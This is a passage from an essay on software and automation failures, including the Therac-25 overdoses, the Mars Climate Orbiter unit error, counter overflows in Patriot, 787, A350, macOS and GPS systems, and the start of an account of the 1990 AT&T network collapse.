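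The console showed no dose, and after five or six seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed "P", and the patient received a second exposure. AECL estimated each exposure at 4,000 to 5,000 rad.

AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero value on every pass instead of adding to it. Counter overflows have also caused problems in other systems, including airliners.

### What testing missed

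AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". The company had done a little testing on a simulator but most of it on the complete machine.

The machine could easily run for a long time without triggering the Tyler fault. To trigger it, an operator had to enter the wrong mode, reach the command line, correct the mode and return to the command line, all within about 8 seconds. Leveson and Turner do not report how quickly testers typed before the machine went on sale, but after both Tyler accidents, AECL's engineers typed too slowly to trigger the fault. Experienced operators typed faster because they repeated the task every day. In the terms used for the lift, the operational profile moved towards the failure region as the operators got faster.

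Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very short period. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. Leveson (1995) argued in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that AECL had confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. She also argued that standard testing would probably have missed the known errors because of the program's design. A simpler design with better synchronisation would have left fewer timing cases to test.

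### Probabilities without a basis

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a hazard into the events that could cause it and gives each a probability. The analysis put the chance of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10⁻⁹. The report did not justify either number.

Its numbers could not cover the Tyler fault because the analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. The only computer errors they considered were those caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. In terms of the earlier formula for identical units, pⁿ + q, they estimated the chance of hardware failure and left out the chance that a design fault would be triggered.

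If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was a probability per treatment, the computer would be expected to select the wrong mode about once in 250 million treatments. At Tyler, the beam was set for one mode and the turntable for another twice in three weeks.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch, one of three that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the fault and told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It still changed the switch system and told hospitals in a letter that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed an unexplained burn three months later, the hospital's physicist relied partly on that letter to rule out the machine as the cause.

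### The manufacturer's denials

AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injuries. After the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Still told Rose that the company later warned him that his comments to colleagues were libellous unless he had proof.

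In February 1986, AECL told Yakima that the burn "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. It also wrote that apparently no other patients had suffered similar injuries. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Hager said AECL staff also told him they knew of no overexposure accidents, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury the previous summer.

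When Rose asked AECL about Leveson and Turner's article in 1994, the company said the article was inaccurate in places and did not give it enough credit for responding quickly, but declined to identify the errors. Leveson had also been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. Still, much of the evidence for AECL's earlier denials comes from the company's own letters and its employees' testimony.

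The denials made it harder for hospitals to connect the accidents. Hospitals did not have to report injuries to the FDA, and each physicist was investigating what seemed to be an isolated event. After Hager found the trigger, AECL told users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA found this notice inadequate because it did not explain the defect or its danger.

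### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-20, an older machine with both modes, contained the fault that caused the Tyler accidents but injured nobody. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, apparently without the company's quality assurance manager knowing.

At the University of Chicago, students trained on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, then worked normally for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, heard about the Tyler accidents and experimented with the students' editing mistakes. He found that particular sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same software error as in the Tyler accidents.

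The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and prevented it from turning on when the settings were wrong. The fault that killed patients on the Therac-25 was therefore only a nuisance on the Therac-20. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only as part of the system around it. The reuse problem on Ariane 5 was similar, except that there the flight path had changed, whereas AECL had removed a protection.

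Borger's students, who were beginners, also triggered the fault through unusual editing, while the skilled operator at Tyler triggered it by typing quickly. Both were using the keyboard in ways the designers had allowed.

### Did the operator cross a limit?

At Tyler, the operator was treating a patient with a valid prescription and correcting a typing error with a key provided for that purpose. AECL did not tell users to avoid the key until after both accidents, so she was not violating that limit. This contradicts the claim that engineered automation fails only outside its declared domain.

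She also could not see that anything was wrong before she turned on the beam, because the screen showed the corrected mode and confirmed the settings. The machine paused and displayed Malfunction 54 only after the first overdose, too late to warn her of it. She pressed "P" after the pause at the first accident. At the second accident she did not, and the patient still died.

The message was also a poor warning because operators saw many malfunctions that did not affect patients. A therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make such malfunctions stop treatment completely. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

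The Tyler and Yakima faults are the clearest examples so far of coding errors, although an FDA reviewer complained that AECL seemed to have little written software specification to compare the program with. Leveson and Turner thought that most computer-related accidents came instead from errors in requirements, and Leveson still held that view in 2017.

The Therac-25 is weaker evidence against the more careful version of the claim, which covers only manufacturers that follow good safety practice. AECL had removed standard interlocks, documented its software poorly and left software errors out of its safety analysis. A hospital could not easily have known this. The FDA had required only a pre-market notification showing that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

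Leveson and Turner warned against treating either programming error as the whole cause. They blamed overconfidence in software, weak investigation of accidents, unrealistic risk assessments and poor engineering practice. They also argued that there would always be another bug. Repairing the Tyler fault would not have repaired the Yakima fault, and after Yakima the FDA identified at least two more software features that could expose patients unnecessarily.

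The final corrections, which the FDA approved in 1987, included software repairs, a separate device to monitor the turntable and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. Rose describes how David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, tested the modified machine with an AECL representative. They disconnected its safety mechanisms one by one, restored the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software. The single-pulse circuit still shut the machine down.

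## Mars Climate Orbiter (1999): a unit error that produced plausible numbers

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a program on Earth kept producing believable numbers that were all too small by the same factor. The Therac-25 at Tyler had at least displayed a malfunction code after each overdose.

The orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian climate and relay signals for a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver, built the orbiter and monitored it in flight. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission for NASA, and its navigators calculated the orbiter's path. On 23 September 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers lost its radio signal as it passed behind the planet, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never regained contact.

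A week later, JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) reported that one team had used English units (inches, feet and pounds) and the other metric. The fullest account is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), which the board finished within four weeks of its appointment.

### What the program computed

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft tended to turn it, and the wheels countered this by spinning faster. Before they reached their maximum speed, the orbiter fired small thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly.

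Navigators have to account for these pushes because nothing in space slows the spacecraft down again. A velocity change of one millimetre per second shifts its position by about 86 metres in a day and more than 8 kilometres in 100 days.

A ground program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") calculated the pushes from data the orbiter sent to Earth after each firing. For each thruster, it combined the firing time with the manufacturer's performance figure to get the impulse, which is force multiplied by time. It wrote the result to a file, which JPL's navigation software used to update the estimated trajectory.

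The Software Interface Specification required the file to give impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES gave it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force equals 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter's own computer made the same calculation in the correct units.

NASA's training case study *Lost In Translation* (2009) wrongly states that the ground software increased the figures. A pound-force is larger than a newton, so the same push is a smaller number in pounds-force.

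### From one firing to the final altitude

A firing changes the orbiter's velocity by its impulse divided by the orbiter's mass, which was 629 kg at launch. As an invented example, suppose that one firing delivers 4.45 newton-seconds, about what a force of 0.9 newtons delivers in five seconds.

- The true change in velocity is 4.45 ÷ 629 = 0.0071 metres per second, or 7.1 millimetres per second.
- SM_FORCES writes "1.00", meaning one pound-force second.
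- The navigation software reads "1.00" as one newton-second and calculates 1 ÷ 629 = 0.0016 metres per second, or 1.6 millimetres per second.

The velocity estimate is now wrong by 5.5 millimetres per second. If the error went uncorrected, the orbiter would be about 47 km from its estimated position after 100 days.

The orbiter fired its thrusters for this purpose 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Its solar array stuck out on one side, so sunlight turned it more strongly than it turned Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical arrays. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter by 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but later decided this was unnecessary and dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

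Random errors of this size would have partly cancelled out, but SM_FORCES made the same proportional error every time. Hundreds of such errors could add up to thousands of kilometres. The final error was much smaller because the navigators also tracked the orbiter by radio and kept adjusting their estimate.

On 15 September, the orbiter made its last scheduled course correction. The altitudes below are for its closest approach to Mars on arrival.

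| Calculation | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned, after the last scheduled correction | 226 km |
| Estimated during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimated about an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km |
| Minimum that NASA considered survivable | 80 km |
| Recalculated after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

*Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the orbiter's journey at 461 million miles (742 million km). The orbiter arrived 169 km too low, an error of less than one part in four million of that distance, but enough to take it into the atmosphere.

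### Signs during the cruise

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the SM_FORCES files because the files had several formatting errors and incorrect specifications for the spacecraft's attitude. Instead, Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when a firing was happening, and the navigators estimated its effect themselves.

Engineers finished repairing the files in April 1999, and within a week the navigators could see that the figures underestimated the effect of the firings. The formatting errors had been obvious because they made the files unusable, but they had also hidden the unit error for four months. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, criticised the project for continuing to rely on the supposedly repaired software without manual checks or alternative calculations.

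The navigators had trouble measuring the discrepancy because they tracked the orbiter mainly through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, a change in frequency that shows only motion towards or away from Earth. Most of the thrust from the firings was perpendicular to the line between the orbiter and Earth. It was also perpendicular to the flight path, so it pushed the orbiter towards a lower pass over Mars.

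There were still signs of the error. Through the spring and summer, the Doppler shifts observed around thruster firings did not match the expected ones. As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators also compared estimates of its path from Doppler data, from distance measurements and from both. The estimate from Doppler data alone consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference.

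The best available check came from the spacecraft, which routinely calculated the change in velocity from each thruster firing and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the unit error.

The navigators raised their concerns by email and in conversation, but nobody reported the anomaly through JPL's formal procedure. In its second report, NASA (2000) identified this lack of discipline as central to the navigation failure, because a formal report would have required someone to pursue the problem until it was resolved.

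Only the navigation team's leader and one navigator were handling the orbiter, while their group was also running two other Mars missions. They had joined shortly before launch, missed the design reviews and assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor.

### Why the orbiter made no extra manoeuvre

The flight plan allowed for an optional fifth correction, which could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude. The team discussed it shortly before arrival and decided against it. According to NASA, they had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures, and the orbiter's automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send and check new commands. Changing the orbit could also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for Mars Polar Lander. The project had no agreed criteria for when to use the manoeuvre.

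SpaceDaily's *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (1999) gives a more critical account, based on reporting by *Aviation Week* and an anonymous engineer with contacts at JPL. It says that managers decided on 19 September not to raise the altitude by a further 40 km. They feared that an extra manoeuvre might put the spacecraft into a protective mode and make it miss its orbit, and thought the navigation data too unreliable to justify the risk. The calculated altitude was then 150 to 180 km, supposedly accurate to within 10 km, but the true error was around 100 km.

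Another 40 km would have put the orbiter at about 97 km. That is above NASA's minimum survivable altitude of 80 km, but SpaceDaily puts the minimum between 85 and 98 km, so the manoeuvre might have saved the spacecraft, though not certainly.

SpaceDaily's source blamed managers who expected the same accuracy as on earlier missions. The mishap board similarly found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine", but it did not report that anyone had recognised that the course would destroy the spacecraft and ignored it. The decision would have been reasonable if the estimates had been right, because even the last one left a margin of 30 km. But the estimates came from a model that used the wrong thrust, and the stated uncertainty did not account for that error.

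### The requirement was right

The mishap board found that the interface specification required newton-seconds. The software's developers, who had the most to gain from a missing requirement, also accepted that it called for metric units. Early on, the Los Angeles Times had reported that it was unclear whether Lockheed Martin's contract specified the units, and the space journalist James Oberg had claimed that JPL never specified them.

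Their explanation, which Leveson quotes, is that they had started from the software for Mars Global Surveyor. The thruster manufacturer supplied its equations in English units, and the earlier team had correctly included the conversion factor of 4.45, but had buried it in the equation without a clear comment. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers had to change the equation, and they did not recognise the factor. The Ariane 5 project had left old code unchanged to avoid introducing a fault in this way, but here the change was necessary.

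Verification should have caught the unit error, since every output was wrong and comparing just one with a hand calculation in newton-seconds would have revealed it. The mishap board found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end against the interface specification. It was also unclear whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. NASA's second report added that the project had not properly identified which software was critical to the mission, so the program did not get the level of review it needed.

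The board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause, which NASA's rules defined as the first action in the chain that policy or practice could have controlled. It listed eight contributing causes:

- undetected errors in modelling the spacecraft's velocity changes
- navigators who were unfamiliar with the spacecraft
- the decision not to make the fifth correction
- a poor handover from development to operations
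- poor communication between teams
- too few navigators
- inadequate training
- inadequate verification of the ground software

Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that the problem "was not the error" but the failure to detect it. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) also argued that errors are inevitable in complex space systems, so projects need checks that catch them. This is sensible advice for managers, but the error itself matters for the claim that engineered automation fails only at clear limits, because the checks would have had nothing to catch if the program had met its specification.

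### Whether any limit was crossed

SM_FORCES clearly had a coding fault. AECL had little written specification for the Therac-25's program, but JPL and Lockheed Martin had a document that stated the required units. SM_FORCES violated that requirement while processing ordinary data from a spacecraft on its planned mission. NASA's second report noted that the spacecraft "operated as commanded". The case contradicts the claim that failures occur only outside the declared domain.

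The program's output was equally wrong for every thruster firing, but the errors accumulated, and there were far more firings than the navigators expected. With fewer firings, the orbiter might have survived.

A better defence is that the claim covers only automation that engineers have shown to work, and SM_FORCES never worked. Every thruster firing triggered the fault, so any competent test would have found it, whereas the fault at Tyler depended on rare timing and the one on Ariane 5 on a new flight path. The orbiter is therefore weak evidence against this more careful version of the claim. It also shows how much that version depends on people doing the checks, even at JPL, whose record gave outsiders good reason to trust it.

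The orbiter is stronger evidence against the claim that operators can tell when something has gone wrong. The navigators noticed a discrepancy within a week but did not learn its cause or size until after the loss. An automatic check on the range of the values would probably have missed the error too, because a long firing in pound-force seconds can give the same number as a short one in newton-seconds. SM_FORCES followed explicit instructions and still produced plausible wrong answers for months, though people often associate such answers with learned models. Leveson wrote that in almost all the software-related accidents she knew of, the software had done something wrong rather than stopped working.

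One advantage of specified software here was that the error could be found and corrected quickly. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the teams had identified the factor of 4.45. Because the factor was the same for every firing, they could correct all the past data at once. According to NASA, they also corrected the software for Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right trajectory.

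NASA lost the lander anyway, most likely because of a faulty specification. Its leg sensors were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. According to Leveson, the program probably took the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

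## Clocks and counters that run out: Patriot, Boeing 787, Airbus A350 and GPS

SM_FORCES was wrong from its first output. Other programs work correctly for days or months and then fail only because they have run too long without a restart, even though the missile battery or airliner is operating as usual.

### How a clock goes wrong

Programs usually measure time by adding one to a counter at every tick of a clock. A counter with n bits can hold 2ⁿ different values, so it runs out after 2ⁿ ticks. If the programmer reserves half of the values for negative numbers, it runs out after 2ⁿ⁻¹. The one-byte counter in the Therac-25 ran out after 256 steps, but larger counters can last for years:

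| Counter | Length of one tick | Runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, half reserved for negative numbers | 0.01 seconds | 2³¹ ticks, or 248.6 days |
| 32 bits, no negative numbers | 0.001 seconds | 2³² ticks, or 49.7 days |
| 10 bits | 1 week | 1,024 weeks, or 19.6 years |
| 13 bits | 1 week | 8,192 weeks, or 157 years |

A counter can run out without causing a failure. On a clock face, a meeting from 11 to 2 lasts three hours, although 2 is the smaller number. A program can calculate intervals correctly in the same way, provided the interval is shorter than one full cycle. Failures occur when code assumes that a later time always has a larger number, or treats the overflow as an error and shuts something down.

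A clock can also drift long before its counter is full. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimal. If a program counts tenths of a second and converts the count to seconds by multiplying it by a stored value slightly below one tenth, the error grows in proportion to the running time.

### Patriot at Dhahran

This kind of drift disabled an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The battery, which was protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at it. The main account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO).

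When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, a part of the system called the range gate predicts where the object should appear next and processes only the radar signals from that area. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer had to convert to a number with a fractional part. Its registers, the small stores in which it does arithmetic, were only 24 bits long, so the conversion lost precision. GAO did not publish the stored value of a tenth, but its figures fit a register that keeps 23 binary places and drops the rest. Since 0.1 × 2²³ is 838,860.8, the register would hold 838,860 and lose 0.8 of a unit:

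error per tick = 0.8 ÷ 2²³ = 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, which gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. This is exactly the figure in GAO's table:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

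The shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 mph (about 1,680 metres per second), which would make the last shift 575 metres. A prediction needs only the time between two moments, so if both clock readings had the same proportional error, most of it would cancel out. GAO did not explain why the error didn't cancel.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a Patriot would reach that limit after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. Nobody in the project office did this calculation. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running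 their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way, but they did not specify a number of hours. They presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. When the Scud arrived, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

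Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crews could not see the drift because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had refused to attach portable recorders, fearing that these would shut the system down. The Israelis found the shift because they had used recorders.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. Running for 100 hours in one place was therefore arguably outside the design, much as Ariane 5's trajectory was outside Ariane 4's. This could support the claim that engineered automation fails only outside clear limits, but the Army had placed its batteries in permanent positions, and GAO mentioned no documented maximum running time. The message of 21 February came closest to giving one, but it did not say how many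 hours were too many.

### Running-time limits on airliners

Regulators have since published exact running-time limits for several airliners. In April 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, for all Boeing 787s. According to the directive (Federal Register, 2015), a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode.

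The 787 has four main units of this kind for the generators on its engines. If all four had started at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all AC power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA warned that the crew could lose control of the aircraft.

This would be a common-cause failure, as on Ariane 5, but here it depends on when the units were last restarted. Maintenance staff could keep the units from failing together by restarting them on different days, a simple remedy that was not available for Ariane 5.

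To prevent this failure, the FAA required airlines to power down the aircraft at least every 120 days. In 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced this requirement with new software for the generator control units. Two later documents with the same title, a proposal of January 2020 and a final rule of October 2020, concern the 787's three flight control modules, which might all reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. A 2016 directive had required airlines to repeatedly restart either the whole aircraft or the modules.

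Another 787 directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), took effect that April. It concerned the network that carries flight-critical data such as airspeed, altitude and attitude. A monitor checks the age of each message so that the displays do not present old data as current. After 51 days of continuous power, this monitor might stop working. If a network switch also failed, both pilots might see a misleading airspeed with no failure message or stall warning.

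The danger is similar to that on the Mars Climate Orbiter, because old airspeed data looks just like current data. It also takes two failures, and after 51 days the first might go unnoticed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found a much shorter limit on the Airbus A350. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017) followed events in service in which some electronic systems lost communication with the aircraft's network. Airlines had reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. Analysis showed that the loss of communication could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, just over six days. EASA published the same limit for the A380.

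| System | Continuous power | Possible result | Had it happened? | Restart required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 generator control units | 248 days | Loss of all AC power | Boeing found it in laboratory tests; the FAA reported no case in flight | At least every 120 days |
| 787 flight control modules | 22 days | All three reset at once | The FAA cited a report that it might | Repeated restarts of the aircraft or the modules |
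| 787 data network monitor | 51 days | Old data shown as valid if a switch also fails | The FAA cited a report that the monitor might be lost, and no case in flight | Repeated restarts, at intervals set in a Boeing bulletin |
| A350 network | 149 hours | Partial or total loss of some systems | Yes, in service; EASA did not state whether in flight | On the ground, at least every 149 hours |

EASA's revised A350 directive, *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2018), took effect in July 2019 and allowed airlines to end the restarts by updating the software.

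None of these directives gives the size of a counter. A 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, with half its values reserved for negative numbers, would run out after 248.6 days, so the generator control units probably contained one. But a matching time does not prove which counter was used. For example, the A350's limit fits a 32-bit counter with 8,000 ticks per second, which would run out after 149.1 hours, but it also fits one with 4,000 ticks per second and half its values reserved. The 51-day limit fits neither of the 32-bit counters in the first table. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) equates 51 days with 1,000 hours, but 51 days is 1,224 hours.

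Before the limit was published, according to the same notification, no rule required airlines to restart any of the 961 Boeing 787s in the world fleet within 51 days. Boeing had told the airlines about the problem in January 2020. In March, the FAA told other countries' aviation authorities and asked them not to release the information to the public "at this time".

### The same number on a Mac

Counters of this kind still cause failures. In April 2026, the AI company Photon reported in *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking* that its Macs stopped opening new network connections after about 49.7 days without a restart. The company reproduced the failure on two machines. *Tahoe TCP Overflow Bug* (2026) quotes Photon's limit as 49 days, 17 hours, 2 minutes and 47 seconds, which is 2³² milliseconds.

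The overflow alone would have done no harm. According to TechSpot's *Weird macOS bug blocking new network connections*, the counter returned to zero as expected, but a guard meant to keep the clock from running backwards then froze it. macOS needed the clock to determine when to discard closed connections, so they piled up until there was no room for new ones. Existing connections and the "ping" command, a common test of whether a computer is reachable, still worked, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong.

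The hosting company GreenMini reports in *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime* that the fault affected only macOS 26.0 to 26.3 and that Apple fixed it in 26.4. If so, the fault was new, and long experience with earlier versions of macOS would not have revealed it.

Long running times can also matter in data centres. Google Cloud's *Known issues* tells customers whose work stops on certain machines with NVIDIA B200 processors to check whether the machine has been running for more than 65 days. If it has, they must reset the processors.

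### GPS week numbers

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a count of seconds within the week. The week number in the main civilian signal has only ten bits, so it counts from 0 to 1,023 and starts again. The count began in January 1980 and returned to zero in August 1999 and on 6 April 2019. According to the US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover*, devices that use only this signal will reach the next rollover on 20 November 2038. Newer signals have a 13-bit week number, which will last until 2137.

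A receiver that picks up week 5 cannot determine from this number alone whether the year is 1980, 1999 or 2019, so its programmers have to supply more information. One method is to store a base date and assume that the current date falls within the following 1,024 weeks, but this only postpones the failure. A receiver with a base date of 1 January 2004 would handle the 2019 rollover correctly but start showing the wrong date in August 2023.

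Choices like this could explain why some equipment failed several months before or after April 2019. The same government page warned that, on 24 October 2021, older versions of two programs that set computer clocks might jump back exactly 1,024 weeks, to 10 March 2002. The bug was in the software, not in GPS, and its date was not on the published list of rollovers.

The best-documented failure of 2019 was that of New York City's wireless network, which the city used for public safety and other services. It went down on the night of 6 April and was not fully working again until 17 April. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* reported that officials lost their connection to traffic lights at more than 12,000 places.

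The network's radio sites relied on GPS receivers for the very precise time they needed to stay synchronised. After the rollover, the receivers lost their lock on the satellites. The sites kept running on stored data until it expired, then went offline one by one.

Gartner investigated the failure for the city, and its *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) calls the rollover "a mathematical certainty". The Department of Homeland Security had warned of it a year earlier, and an update for the receivers was already on sale. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install the update, but nobody raised this with the city beforehand. The network had been fully operational only since 2009, so it had never been through a rollover. The city was planning to retire the network and had asked its agencies to leave it by June 2019, two months after the failure.

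Australia's weather service had to update the GPS receivers on its 56 weather balloons on 8 April. According to Spirent, a company that sells equipment for testing such receivers, the weather service's supplier had warned it only the day before, after the rollover. Most users had no trouble. StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it* listed the city's network and a few cancelled flights among the few disruptions in the United States.

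### The GPS timing error of January 2016

GPS also supplies precise time to telephone networks and power grids, and in January 2016 that time was wrong for more than 13 hours. The US Air Force, quoted in GPS World's *World Dodges GPS Bullet*, traced the problem to ground software and said it occurred when operators removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation. The error did not come from a counter running out.

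GPS keeps its own time, and the satellites broadcast a small correction that receivers use to convert it to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's standard. Apart from whole seconds, the correction is

A₀ + A₁ × (time since the reference date),

where A₀ is an offset and A₁ is its rate of change. In their analysis, Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January*, found that 15 satellites had broadcast a faulty set of these values. A₀ was −13.7 microseconds, when it should have been within a few billionths of a second of zero. The reference date was 11 May 2014, which was 625 days in the past. Over those 625 days, the tiny A₁ added about 0.7 microseconds, so receivers that applied the full formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds and those that ignored A₁ by 13.7.

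The 13-microsecond error did not affect navigation, but it mattered to users who needed precise time, because it was about 300 times larger than the 40-nanosecond accuracy GPS is normally supposed to provide. The operators did not notice the problem until users reported it. By the Air Force's account, they confirmed it more than eight hours after the first faulty broadcast.

Nobody could have predicted the date of this failure, as they could for the 2019 rollover, because it took what Kovach and colleagues called a rare combination of events. Receivers had a better defence against it, however, because the GPS specification gives each set of values a validity period of six days. A receiver that checked the date would have rejected values from 2014, and a correct set was always available from another satellite, anywhere in the world. Many receivers did reject the faulty values, and Chronos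 Technology (2016) also recorded some receivers that showed no effect.

The New York receivers needed an update for a particular date, whereas the receivers that kept working in 2016 had a general check that caught an error nobody had predicted. Such a check cannot catch every error, and Kovach and colleagues warned that their proposed rule for choosing between sets would still accept wrong values with a plausible date.

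### A limit that operators cannot see

Engineers who know the size of a counter and the length of its tick can calculate when it will run out to a fraction of a second. To predict the Ariane 5 failure, they would have needed flight data, and to predict the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler, they would have needed to know how fast an operator would type.

To its operators, a 787 on its 248th day of continuous power looks the same as on its first, and it flies the same routes with the same load. Declared operating domains usually list outside conditions, such as temperature and weight, but the time since the last restart is internal to the system. To stay within the limit, an airline would need to know that the counter exists and when the power was last cut.

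Ordinary testing is also bad at finding such faults, because the counter starts again at each restart, however many hours of use accumulate in total. A hundred tests of ten hours each add up to 1,000 hours, but in none of them would a Patriot's clock drift far enough to lose a Scud. AECL's 2,700 hours of use would be weak evidence about a clock for the same reason. Engineers can shorten the test by starting with the counter close to its maximum, but only if they think to check the counter. After Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test to find out whether long running times caused other problems.

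The 787's generator control units best support the more careful version of the claim. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory, and the FAA set a limit of less than half the time to failure. An airline that now ran uncorrected units for 248 days would be breaking a published rule. The A350 failures came before the rule, so they happened in what the aircraft's owners reasonably took to be normal use. Although the 787 had passed certification, the FAA had to issue running-time rules for three separate systems on it between 2015 and 2020, and finding the 248-day limit had not led anyone straight to the 51-day one.

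## The AT&T network collapse of January 1990

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, a New York switch in AT&T's long-distance telephone network reset itself after a minor hardware problem. For the next nine hours, the network's switches kept knocking one another out of service, and about half of all calls failed. Restarts spread this failure, whereas restarting a Patriot battery or an airliner clears its counters before they can do harm.

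AT&T carried about 70% of American long-distance traffic at the time. The best source on the mechanism is the company's own technical report, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*. It mentions only "a software flaw" and includes no code.

### How one switch learns that another is back

A long-distance switch is a computer that connects calls between regions. AT&T had 114 of them, all 4ESS models. They coordinated over a separate data network, CCS7, which carried messages about calls but not the calls themselves.

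Each switch kept a status map of which other switches were working. The map sat in a processor that linked the switch to CCS7, and every switch had a second such processor as a spare. When a switch found a fault in its own equipment, it went through a routine that took four to six seconds:

1. It asked its neighbours to send no new calls.
2. The neighbours marked it as out of service on their maps.
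3. It reset the faulty equipment.
4. It resumed work, and the neighbours marked it as back in service.

Callers normally noticed nothing.

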